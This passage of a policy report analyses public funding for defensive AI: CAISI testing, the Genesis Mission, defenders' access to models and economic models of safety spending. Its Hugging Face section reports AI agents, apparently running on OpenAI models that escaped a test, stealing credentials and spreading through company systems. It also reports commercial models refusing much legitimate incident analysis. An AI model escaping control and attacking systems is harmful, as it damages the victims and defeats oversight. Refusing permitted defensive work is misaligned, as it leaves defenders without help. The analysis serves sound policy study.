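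Public money does not guarantee independence either. CAISI's core funding came from Congress and a federal loan, yet the White House removed its director and stopped its reports. A law establishing CAISI and requiring it to publish would make it harder for an administration to do this again.

The United States may soon face the same question about donations. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST, including CAISI. The Institute for Progress suggests using the foundation for fellowships and partnerships while Congress continues to pay for the core work. This division is sensible because a company could then withdraw its donation without ending the tests of its own models.

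### Whether testing builds any defences

A test can show that a model will help with a cyberattack, but it doesn't make the model any less dangerous. The $16 million increase for CAISI would pay for about 27 average grants from the Alignment Project, each of which might produce a new way to protect people. By this comparison, the American approach seems to fund finding dangers but not protecting people from them.

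Several groups can act on test results. Developers can fix the flaws that AISI reports before they release a model, and businesses can choose a safer model than DeepSeek's. Network defenders can prepare, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged them to do after AISI's December results. Researchers also need tests to tell whether a new safeguard works. Deepfake detectors, for example, looked nearly perfect until outsiders tested them on recent fakes.

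All these benefits depend on someone learning the results and acting on them. No law obliges American companies or agencies to follow CAISI's advice, and the public has not been able to read its new reports since June. Under these conditions, extra money for testing would achieve much less than the budget request implies. As with Oak Ridge's Photon, the number of serious flaws CAISI found and the number developers then fixed would be a better measure than the volume of testing.

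## Public money for general-purpose AI and for defenders' access to it

The $27 million that the Trump administration requested for CAISI is far less than it plans to spend on AI for science. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The mission is building shared AI tools that scientists can use on many problems, from fusion reactors to childhood cancer. Another alternative to purpose-built defensive AI is to help hospitals, utilities and other defenders use the general-purpose models that companies already sell or give away.

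### What the Genesis Mission pays for

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is connecting its supercomputers, laboratory equipment and scientific data to AI models on one platform. The department published 26 research challenges in February 2026 and called for proposals in March, according to the House Science Committee.

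The Department of Energy selected 278 projects for the Genesis Mission, or roughly one in 18 of the about 5,000 submissions reported by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The winners will also get computing time and access to commercial models. The largest project, led by Idaho National Laboratory, is a three-year, $60 million effort to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

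The 26 challenges cover energy, basic science and national security, with subjects such as cheaper construction, critical materials and quantum computing. In July the White House published a broader list for all the participating agencies, which keeps some of these subjects and adds others, such as chronic disease. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) names 18 challenges and puts three of them under the heading of protecting the nation from emerging threats:

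- Detecting biological threats early and working out where they came from, by combining genetic, medical and environmental data
- Speeding up the discovery and testing of materials for the nuclear deterrent
- Tracing nuclear material, or the debris from a nuclear explosion, back to its source

The first and third are clearly defensive. The second is borderline, because a deterrent may protect a country but the AI would help build weapons. A challenge on the power grid aims for cheaper and more reliable electricity and doesn't mention attackers. None of the 18 challenges is about securing software or protecting AI systems, although NIST's director said the agency would apply AI to cybersecurity as part of the mission.

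### How much of the $5 billion is new

The Department of Energy's original call for proposals offered $293 million (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026), or just over $1 million for each of the 278 projects later selected. More than 15 agencies together plan to put $5 billion into the wider mission. Skinner, writing for the State Science and Technology Institute, described the 278 projects as sharing up to $5 billion, which seems to merge two announcements from the same day. The Energy Department can still cancel any of the awards, because selection only starts a negotiation.

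The White House did not break the total down by agency, but Skinner lists several contributions.

| Contribution | Sum | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's 278 projects | $293 million | Awards under negotiation |
| Defence department, 2026 | Over $200 million | "On track" to be committed |
| Defence department, 2027 | Over $1.3 billion | Congress had not yet approved 2027 budgets |
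| NSF, 20 automated laboratories | $400 million over four years | Award announced |
| NSF, data centres and services | $83 million | Award announced |
| NSF, data sets for AI | $100 million | Open for proposals until November |

These sums add up to about $2.4 billion, so they account for less than half of the total even if the White House counted all of them. More than half of that $2.4 billion is defence money for 2027, which only Congress can provide.

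Much of the rest is existing science money with a new purpose. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also said total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The administration asked for $4.0 billion for NSF for 2027, down from $8.75 billion in 2026, and NSF expected to fund 7% of proposals instead of 18%. If Congress agreed, a university could win a Genesis grant and still lose money overall. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes the mission as part of a wider effort to redirect science funding towards AI.

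The clearest new money came before the mission, in a July 2025 law that gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and the National Nuclear Security Administration $115 million for AI in national security. The Department of Energy (2026) separately counts more than $800 million in non-federal support promised by outside partners.

The best-funded defensive item on Skinner's list is the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing facility that the defence department is developing with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It starts with $30 million in 2026, and the department projects $150 million for 2027, about 12% of its planned Genesis spending for that year.

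### Public computing and publicly funded models

Governments can also pay for the computing that general-purpose AI needs. The National AI Research Resource gives American researchers and students access to computers, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. The federal task force that designed it proposed $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. MacKenzie reported in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the House had passed a 2026 spending bill with $30 million for the resource, about 7% of the proposed yearly amount.

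Some governments have gone further and paid for whole models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the largest version needed about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take 4.4 million hours, which would cost about $9 million at $2 an hour, excluding salaries, data preparation and failed experiments. The $30 million for the American research resource would pay for about three such training runs.

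Apertus did well among open models on tests in many languages, but it was far behind the frontier models of its time. Its makers published their training data and methods as well as the model.

In 2023 Singapore announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for language models suited to South-East Asia. Engineers at AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first models in its SEA-LION family from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They came to much the same conclusion as ARIA, that public money achieves more when it is spent on adapting models others have trained, and built later versions from open models by Meta, Google and Alibaba. These later versions handle languages such as Indonesian, Tamil and Thai well for their size but do not match frontier models in general ability.

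### How federal AI research money divides

US budget tables give a rough idea of how much AI research money goes to defence against threats. The National Science and Technology Council sorts federal computing research into 12 areas, including AI. Agencies also estimate how much AI work they do in the other 11, such as robotics and cybersecurity. For 2026 they requested $1,834.0 million for the AI area and $988.8 million for AI work in the other areas, a total of $2,822.8 million.

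| Agency | AI area | AI in other areas | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | $171.9m | $576.3m | $748.2m | 26.5% |
| NSF | $412.0m | $104.7m | $516.7m | 18.3% |
| Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | $313.3m | $135.3m | $448.6m | 15.9% |
| Defence, without DARPA | $340.3m | $54.0m | $394.3m | 14.0% |
| DARPA | $241.8m | None listed | $241.8m | 8.6% |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | $82.3m | None listed | $82.3m | 2.9% |
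| Homeland Security | $8.7m | $34.9m | $43.6m | 1.5% |
| All others | $263.7m | $83.6m | $347.3m | 12.3% |

A narrow estimate, counting only AI work in the cybersecurity area, is $65.6 million, or 2.3% of the total. A broad estimate, counting all AI research by the defence department, DARPA, the nuclear weapons agency and Homeland Security, is $762.0 million, or 27%. On the 2025 estimates, the same two methods give 5% and 23%.

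The true figure could lie outside both ranges, because the tables classify research by technology and agency, not by what it protects. A defence department project may help a missile find its target, and a health project may help detect an epidemic. The AI area includes work on making AI systems secure, but the tables don't list a separate sum for it. They count NIST's AI money, which pays for CAISI, as civilian spending.

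The narrow estimate can easily miss defensive work, as DARPA's figures show. In 2024, while the AI Cyber Challenge was running, DARPA reported $185.4 million for cybersecurity and listed none of it as AI-related. The contest's budget may have been reported under AI, where nothing identifies it as cybersecurity. ARPA-H listed $20.0 million for AI-related cybersecurity that year, the same amount it committed to the contest, though the tables do not name the project. The tables have no line for IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder.

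The 2026 figures are also requests. They include a 57% cut to NSF's computing research from 2025, but Congress cut NSF's whole budget by only about 3%. Actual AI spending is therefore likely to be well above $2.8 billion, and the defence agencies' share is likely to be below 27%.

### Giving defenders access first

A government may be able to improve defences without funding a new model. Frontier companies restrict what their models will do to avoid helping attackers, but a restriction that applies to everyone also blocks people trying to protect a network. In 2025, researchers with support from Britain's AI Security Institute proposed "differential access", in which developers give defenders better access than attackers.

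Under this proposal, a developer first measures how much a model could help with attack and defence. It then decides what to protect and ranks possible users by how important they are and how safely they could handle the model. A weak model might go to everyone, with extra help for defenders who are slow to adopt it. For a more capable one, the developer might block requests to write attack code unless they come from a security researcher whose identity it has checked. If a model could match the best government hackers, its developer might keep it private and use it to test other organisations' defences for them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was close to the restrictive end of this range.

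Access alone is not enough for many defenders. A small water company may have nobody who can judge whether a reported flaw is real, and it can't experiment on pumps that supply a town. Under the proposal, companies would give early access to the firms that already sell security products to such utilities, and governments would fund pilots, test equipment and subsidies.

The main problems with giving defenders privileged access are privacy and fairness. A company that gives someone a dangerous tool will want to monitor its use, but a defender's requests may contain customer data or details of the defender's own weaknesses. A scheme that favours large organisations could exclude independent researchers, who have found many important flaws. Attackers would also have a new reason to break into any organisation with privileged access.

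### An order without a budget

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made part of this idea American policy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 30 days to issue directives on expanding AI-enabled defensive tools. The directives also had to help federal agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to these tools. Where appropriate, that access includes "covered frontier models", the government's term for models whose cyberattack capabilities pass a classified threshold.

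The order also asks developers to show such models to the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and to choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary.

The order provides no money, but tells the White House budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could support AI for detecting vulnerabilities. Detection is a poor target because maintainers already have more reported flaws than they can fix. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not make clear how the government would pay for tools for states and local authorities. The Treasury also had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

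Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, argued that the government had put more effort into restricting models than into helping defenders use them. It welcomed CISA's instructions to federal agencies on which flaws to fix first, and wanted the agency to add a catalogue of useful models and harnesses, with worked examples and training. It warned that handing out models produces "noise without signal" unless there are people who can check the results.

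It also cited figures showing that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, less than a day after it becomes public, and that the median time to fully fix flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. Better access to models would shorten that time only if defenders also installed the patches.

### What the companies asked for

In August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter calling for a surge in cyber defence (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, urges governments to fund defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. It calls for hospitals, water utilities and local governments to have capable AI, authorised testing and practical help through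 security firms they trust.

The signatories also ask AI companies for "significant funding" and "responsible model access", but the letter contains no sums or deadlines. Many of the companies that would sell the models and services signed it, and they have a commercial interest in public money for access. These companies also have information that governments lack, because they run their own tests of how quickly models are improving. A government could act on the warning and still make the companies share the cost.

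OpenAI has started a pilot for organisations such as utilities, public hospitals and schools. Its partners also offer more than 35 products and services that use its Daybreak cyber models. Defenders can get these through suppliers they already have, but a public programme that bought them would have to pay for them every year.

### The Army's token bill

The US Army has already faced the problem of token costs. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Project Griffin, a pilot for AI agents that would read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to attacks. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told companies that a pilot that looked great would be no good if it left the Army with an inflated bill.

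Running a general-purpose model on every event could become expensive. Suppose the sensors record 100 million events a day and each takes 200 tokens to describe. An agent that reads them all would process 20 billion tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. If a small detector first discarded the 99% of events that look routine, the cost of the general-purpose model would fall to $73,000 a year. The detector would have to miss very few attacks, because the general-purpose model would not receive the events it discarded.

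This is a strong argument for some purpose-built AI even when general-purpose models are more capable. The industry letter similarly recommends using cheap models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems.

The Army also worries that an attacker could take over an agent and use it against the network. Its requirements include a complete record of the agents' actions, adjustable limits on what an agent may do without approval, an "undo" function and a switch that stops pending actions within seconds. A general-purpose model does not come with these controls, so the Army would pay for a specialised harness as well as for tokens.

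### When commercial models refused to help

In July 2026 an attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data sets, tested defenders' access to AI in a real emergency. AI agents hid the attack in a data set, used it to run code on the company's computers, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI later admitted that the agents were running on its models, which had escaped from a test.

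According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company caught an intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Staff then had to reconstruct what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They gave the log to frontier models through the developers' commercial services, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reported that they "refused a large part of that work".

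Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anybody can download and run. It ran the model on its own computers, so it did not have to send stolen credentials or attack data outside the company. It finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. Hugging Face advised choosing and checking a capable model before an incident and being ready to run it privately. It did not conclude that commercial models should drop their filters.

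The attackers faced no such filters. A defender asking what a piece of attack code does can look exactly like an attacker asking how to use it, so a filter that checks only the request is unlikely to tell them apart. Checking the user's identity in advance would help, but an intruder who steals credentials, as these agents did, might steal the defender's special access too.

According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the industry letter asked companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. The text on OpenAI's website asks only for responsible access. A firm promise would have been more useful to Hugging Face, but only if someone could approve its request over a weekend.

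### What this means for public and open models

GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's log reading, even though AISI had estimated that it was four to seven months behind the frontier. A government therefore has little reason to train a frontier model for this kind of work. It could instead test an existing open-weight model, connect it to forensic tools and keep it ready for defenders.

A national laboratory or CISA could run a small emergency service for less than $5 million a year. Renting 64 chips all year at $2 an hour each would cost $1.1 million. Ten engineers would add $3.5 million, at the $350,000 each that the Institute for Progress assumed for CAISI. Attacks on many organisations at once would require far more computing. The staff may be the more valuable part, because Hugging Face had its own AI experts and powerful computers, and a rural hospital has neither.

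Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the incident also left an American company relying on a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American ones. Running the model privately stops its developer from seeing the data, but the model could still contain hidden flaws or biases. Aspen Digital noted reports in mid-July that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. A ban without a good replacement would have taken away the model that worked. Public testing of the leading open models, including a search for hidden triggers like the ones IARPA's TrojAI programme studied, would help defenders choose among them.

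The Department of Energy is releasing some open-weight models, but for science. Releasing one for defenders would be a harder decision, because attackers could download it too. A model no better at attacks than GLM-5.2 would add little danger, since attackers already have GLM-5.2. A government could keep a much stronger model on its own computers and let defenders send it their logs. Defenders would then need permission again, so officials would have to register hospitals and utilities beforehand and have someone on duty at weekends to grant access.

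## How much governments should spend on defence

A $5 million emergency service could pay for itself by shortening a single long hospital shutdown. How much a government should spend on defensive AI in total is much harder to determine, because it depends on how much protection companies would pay for anyway and how much harm each extra dollar of public money would prevent.

### Why markets may supply too little protection

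The economic case for public money rests on the claims that AI developers bear only part of the harm their products can cause and that much of the benefit of protection goes to people who do not pay for it. If both are true, private spending will fall short, and the government has a reason to make up the difference.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, supports the claim about developers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Many AI harms fall on third parties, such as real people depicted in fake sexual images made with a model. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

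The main objection is that the law can make developers pay for the harm they cause. Victims can already sue AI companies, and if courts charged developers for all of that harm, they would have a strong incentive to prevent it. Insurers could then charge careful developers lower premiums. A company whose model caused a disaster would also lose customers, whatever the courts decided.

Liability works less well when a harm is hard to trace. An attack on a hospital might involve a model developer, another company that built an app on the model, a criminal abroad, and hospital staff who had not installed a patch. Bengio and colleagues think it is uncertain whether existing law can divide responsibility in such cases. A company also cannot pay out more than it has. If a company worth £20 billion causes £100 billion of damage, its owners lose at most a fifth of what society loses. Insurance would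 not fully close that gap, because insurers usually cap their payouts and have few past claims to help them price rare catastrophes. Liability is therefore weakest for large, rare disasters, which are among the main reasons for public defence programmes.

Protecting open-source software benefits people who do not pay for it. When a volunteer fixes a flaw in curl, everyone who uses the tool becomes safer, so each user can wait for someone else to fund the work.

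Much security, however, mostly benefits the organisation that buys it. A bank already has good reason to pay for monitoring its own network, and any organisation can buy offline backups or require a second login step for itself. Companies that sell bug finders and deepfake detectors depend on such customers. The case for public funding is strongest for shared goods, such as public test sets or antibodies against mutations that may never appear. A hospital's security falls in between, because a successful attack also sends patients to neighbouring hospitals.

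Even where markets supply too little, government research may not be the best remedy. Officials can fund a tool that companies were about to build anyway, or one that nobody adopts. A company may also cut its own spending once the government starts to pay. Alternatives include tax credits, security rules, and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. These can work well when officials know what they want and a company could make it. They are less suited to early research, or to work that only a government can do, such as using nuclear secrets to compile a list of warning signs.

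Bengio and colleagues also describe a "funding gap" in society's resilience to AI, meaning known spending is small compared with the possible scale of the risks. AISI's seed grants for protecting society's systems totalled at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has since pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but it is unclear how much will go to resilience.

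Nobody has measured this gap. High spending on AI does not by itself show how much defence is worth buying, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks.

### Speeding up defence relative to attack

Some protection is worth more if it arrives early. Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He argued that even if people will eventually build every possible technology, they can still influence which ones come first. He wanted them to try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many groups could build them.

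By this reasoning, the test is whether research helps defenders more than attackers, which differs from the test in the market-failure argument. Research that helps attackers as much as defenders does nothing to put defence ahead, even if markets badly neglect it.

Later versions differ in how much they would slow technology down. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", in which technology would keep advancing quickly but more effort would go into protection, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He also preferred defences that do not rely on a powerful authority to decide who is trustworthy. By that standard, a secure program that anyone can install is better than a scheme in which a company chooses who may use its model.

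In August 2026 the Institute for Progress proposed that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, incentives would slow that research by shifting their computing and staff towards serving customers, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concentrates on speeding up defence, often by developing AI systems that specialise in it.

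Critics usually object that nobody can reliably separate protective from dangerous research in advance. Models that find vulnerabilities are dual-use, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges, and the separation may be even harder in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI could increase it.

A funder can partly answer this by asking how much a project's output would help attackers and defenders, and for how long. A bug finder's proofs help attackers until people install the patches. DARPA's TRACTOR project aims to translate old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and the resulting safer programs would be much less useful to attackers than those proofs. Offline backups don't help attackers at all. These judgements will sometimes be wrong, but they are good enough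 to rank many proposals before the funder spends any money.

### An illustrative model of the best amount

A simple model shows how the budget depends on the size of the threat and the effectiveness of defence. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an attack would cost society L pounds and has a probability p of happening. Spending s on defence lowers that probability to p × e^(−ks), where k measures how effective the spending is. The government wants to minimise the cost of defence plus the expected loss that remains:

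s + L × p × e^(−ks)

It should keep spending until the last pound prevents exactly one pound of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 = k × L × p × e^(−ks), and solving for s gives the best amount:

s* = ln(kpL) ÷ k

Suppose L is £100 billion, p is 10% and k is 0.5 per £1 billion. Without defence, the expected loss is £10 billion. The first £1 billion of spending prevents about £3.9 billion of that, the second £2.4 billion, the third £1.4 billion and the fourth £0.9 billion. The government should therefore spend about £3.2 billion, because beyond that point each extra pound prevents less than a pound of expected loss. This leaves a 2% risk.

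| Effectiveness (k) | Best spending | Remaining risk | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | £2.3 billion | 1% | £3.3 billion |
| 0.5 | £3.2 billion | 2% | £5.2 billion |
| 0.25 | £3.7 billion | 4% | £7.7 billion |
| 0.1 | Nothing | 10% | £10 billion |

Halving k from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the best amount to spend, because each billion pounds removes less risk and leaves more that is worth paying to remove. At 0.1, the government should spend nothing, because the first pound prevents only a pound of loss and every later pound prevents less. Learning that defensive research works less well than expected could therefore justify either a larger budget or no budget.

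The model also quantifies the market failure. With k at 0.5, a developer that bore half the loss would choose to spend £1.8 billion, and one that bore a fifth would spend nothing. If the developer bearing half the loss cut its spending by a pound for every pound the government spent, the government would have to pay the whole £3.2 billion to reach the best level of protection. More than half of that would replace money the developer would have spent anyway.

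Dual use lowers the effective value of k. If a tool's benefit to defenders is worth 0.5 but its help to attackers cancels out 0.4, the net benefit is only 0.1 and the tool is no longer worth funding.

A government will rarely know k in advance. Suppose there is an even chance that k is 0.5 and an even chance that the research does nothing. A government that had to commit its money immediately should spend £1.8 billion, for an expected total cost of £8.8 billion. If a trial first showed whether the research works, the government could spend £3.2 billion if it does and nothing if it doesn't, and the expected total cost would fall to £7.6 billion. The trial would therefore be worth up to £1.2 billion, which is a strong argument for testing defences independently before buying them on a large scale.

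The model leaves out a lot, including that real threats change while researchers work and that a budget cannot grow faster than the supply of people able to use it well.

### Charles Jones's model of extreme risk

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, used a similar curve in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to study the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones started with the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the US produces per person in a year.

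In the main version of the model, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable half. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the main version | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
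| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Society also values one future generation | 29.5% |

As in the simple model, the best amount to spend is highest when spending is moderately effective. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations, but zero in 33.1%, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

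Even 1% of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, about 100 times what federal agencies requested for all AI research in 2026. But Jones's total covers every way of reducing the risk, whoever pays for it, and most programmes that governments now fund deal with much smaller disasters. The comparison therefore does not mean that governments should multiply their defensive AI budgets by 100.

The biggest uncertainty is how much extinction risk a billion dollars would remove. Nobody has measured this, so Jones assumes a wide range of values. In the comparison with COVID-19, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, but Jones acknowledges that this does not show 4% was the right amount. The model still gives good reason to think that current spending is far too low if the risk is near 1% and money can reduce it moderately well.

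Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached a similarly large figure by a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculated that even if the risk is only about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. Their calculation compares a risky future with one in which the payments remove the danger completely, so the result is the most that society should pay for complete protection, which no research programme can offer.

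### Dividing computing between safety and capability

Computing power, like money, is scarce. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an AI company that divides its computing power between safety research, paying customers and capability research, which makes models stronger. In the model, a regulator wants more safety research but limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed.

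Gan took the level of danger from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In this example, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating programming to beating top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that people lose control of it. Gan assumed that the company starts by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for serving customers. The regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

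| How the company divides its computing | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% on safety throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% on safety throughout, taken from customers | 57.7% |
| Most of the extra safety work early, taken from customers | 51.0% |

The last two options reduce service to customers by the same amount. In the best version, the company starts by devoting more than a third of its computing to safety and returns to 5% about halfway through the rise in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against all the dangers that follow, and customers lose less while models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. If the original risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to about 14%.

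Gan concludes that a company that uses most of its computing for purposes other than serving customers should take the extra computing from capability research rather than from customers. Anthropic is one example, since at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers.

The 75% is a judgement, and Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also has only one company, so no rival reacts when it slows down. For a public funder, the most useful result is that early research can be worth more, but this depends on whether the knowledge keeps its value as models improve.

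Gan also tested how much risk a regulator adds by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works. The increase is at most 0.15 percentage points if safety work does not speed up capability research, but up to 5.9 points in the main case if it does. Finding out whether the research is dual-use before fixing a budget may therefore be more valuable than finding out exactly how productive it is.

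### Calls for a fixed share

The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That spending would include tools to detect and defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns. According to The Logic's *Bengio Hinton and others call for more enforcement spending on AI safety*, the two lead researchers had earlier argued for as much as one dollar on safety for every dollar on capability. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the paper also proposed making companies legally liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent.

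Current spending is probably well below a third, but the available figures measure different things.

The lowest and oldest estimate comes from Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, who said that less than 1% of AI research dealt with attacks on AI systems (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). His estimate predates ChatGPT, the safety institutes and most of today's safety teams, so it is out of date. Growiec and Prettner quote a 2024 estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Geoffrey Hinton, in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?*, put safety at 1% of corporate investment but did not explain how he arrived at the number.

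The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate, reported by Gan, that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. But the estimate relied on staff labelling the work as best they could, and one week at one company may not be typical.

Counting publications is less reliable. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But a short blog post counted as much as a year-long project, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because it started writing more about its products.

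A fixed share is practical because it grows with the industry and, if every company must meet it, a careful one does not fall behind by spending more on safety. But it has little connection to the best amount, which in the simple model depends on the possible loss, its probability and the effectiveness of defence, not on the size of the research budget. If a cheaper training method halved a company's research costs, a one-third rule would halve its safety spending too, even if its models were becoming more dangerous. A constant share also gives up the benefit of acting early, which in Gan's example reduced risk by almost seven percentage points.

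Governments would have the same problem as companies in defining defence. In the 2026 US budget requests, defence made up 2% of AI research money by the narrow estimate and 27% by the broad one, so officials could get much closer to a third just by choosing the broader definition.

Companies could also relabel capability research as safety work, since a better method for making a model follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability. It suggests requiring companies to publish, with limited exceptions, the code and results of any research they count towards a required minimum share of computing for safety. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would then bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their most advanced code out of these experiments,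 which would make the results less relevant to their newest models.

The group would start the minimum at around 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capability research. Regulators would raise it to perhaps 25% only once the arrangement was producing useful safety results without speeding up capability too much. A public funder could similarly start with modest sums for defensive AI and increase them for projects that pass independent tests.

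## What the programmes show about choosing what to fund

Before increasing the money for any project, a government has to compare programmes that paid for very different things.

| Programme | Instrument | Sum | Who was paid | Purpose-built part | Who can use it | Effect of better general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Prizes, donated model credits | $29.5m, plus a bonus round | Security firms and university teams | Harnesses | Anyone with the skills to run them | General coding agents caught up on simple patches |
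| Safeguarded AI | Grants and contracts | £59m | Universities, companies, non-profits | Proof tools and a planned model | Anyone, once the tools are ready | ARIA cancelled the model and kept the tools |
| MediFor and SemaFor | Research contracts | Total not public | Universities, companies, research institutes | Deepfake detectors | Anyone | Better generators made detectors outdated |
| AI Forge | One-year contracts | Up to $1.5m per project | Universities | Ways to inspect, control and protect AI | Anyone | DARPA revises the questions every six months |
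| Nuclear classifier | Agency staff time | Not public | NNSA staff | List of warning signs, classifier | Anthropic, perhaps other AI companies | The list should work with newer models |
| GUIDE | Laboratory programme | Total not public | Livermore and partners | Antibody-design software | Drug developers | A more general method also improved an antibody |
| griDNA | Laboratory's self-chosen research | Not public | Sandia | Grid attack detector | Utilities, if a company sells it | Little so far, because it must run cheaply on site |
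| Alignment Project | Grants, computing credits | Over £27m | Researchers on over 60 projects | Ways to supervise AI | Mainly AI companies | Too early to tell |
| CAISI | Core budget and a loan | About $15m in 2026 | Its own staff | Tests of AI models | Mainly the government | Tests need to keep getting harder |
| Genesis Mission | Negotiated awards | $293m for 278 projects | Universities, laboratories, companies | Little that is defensive | Mainly scientists | Makes its shared tools more useful |

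### How far general-purpose models have caught up

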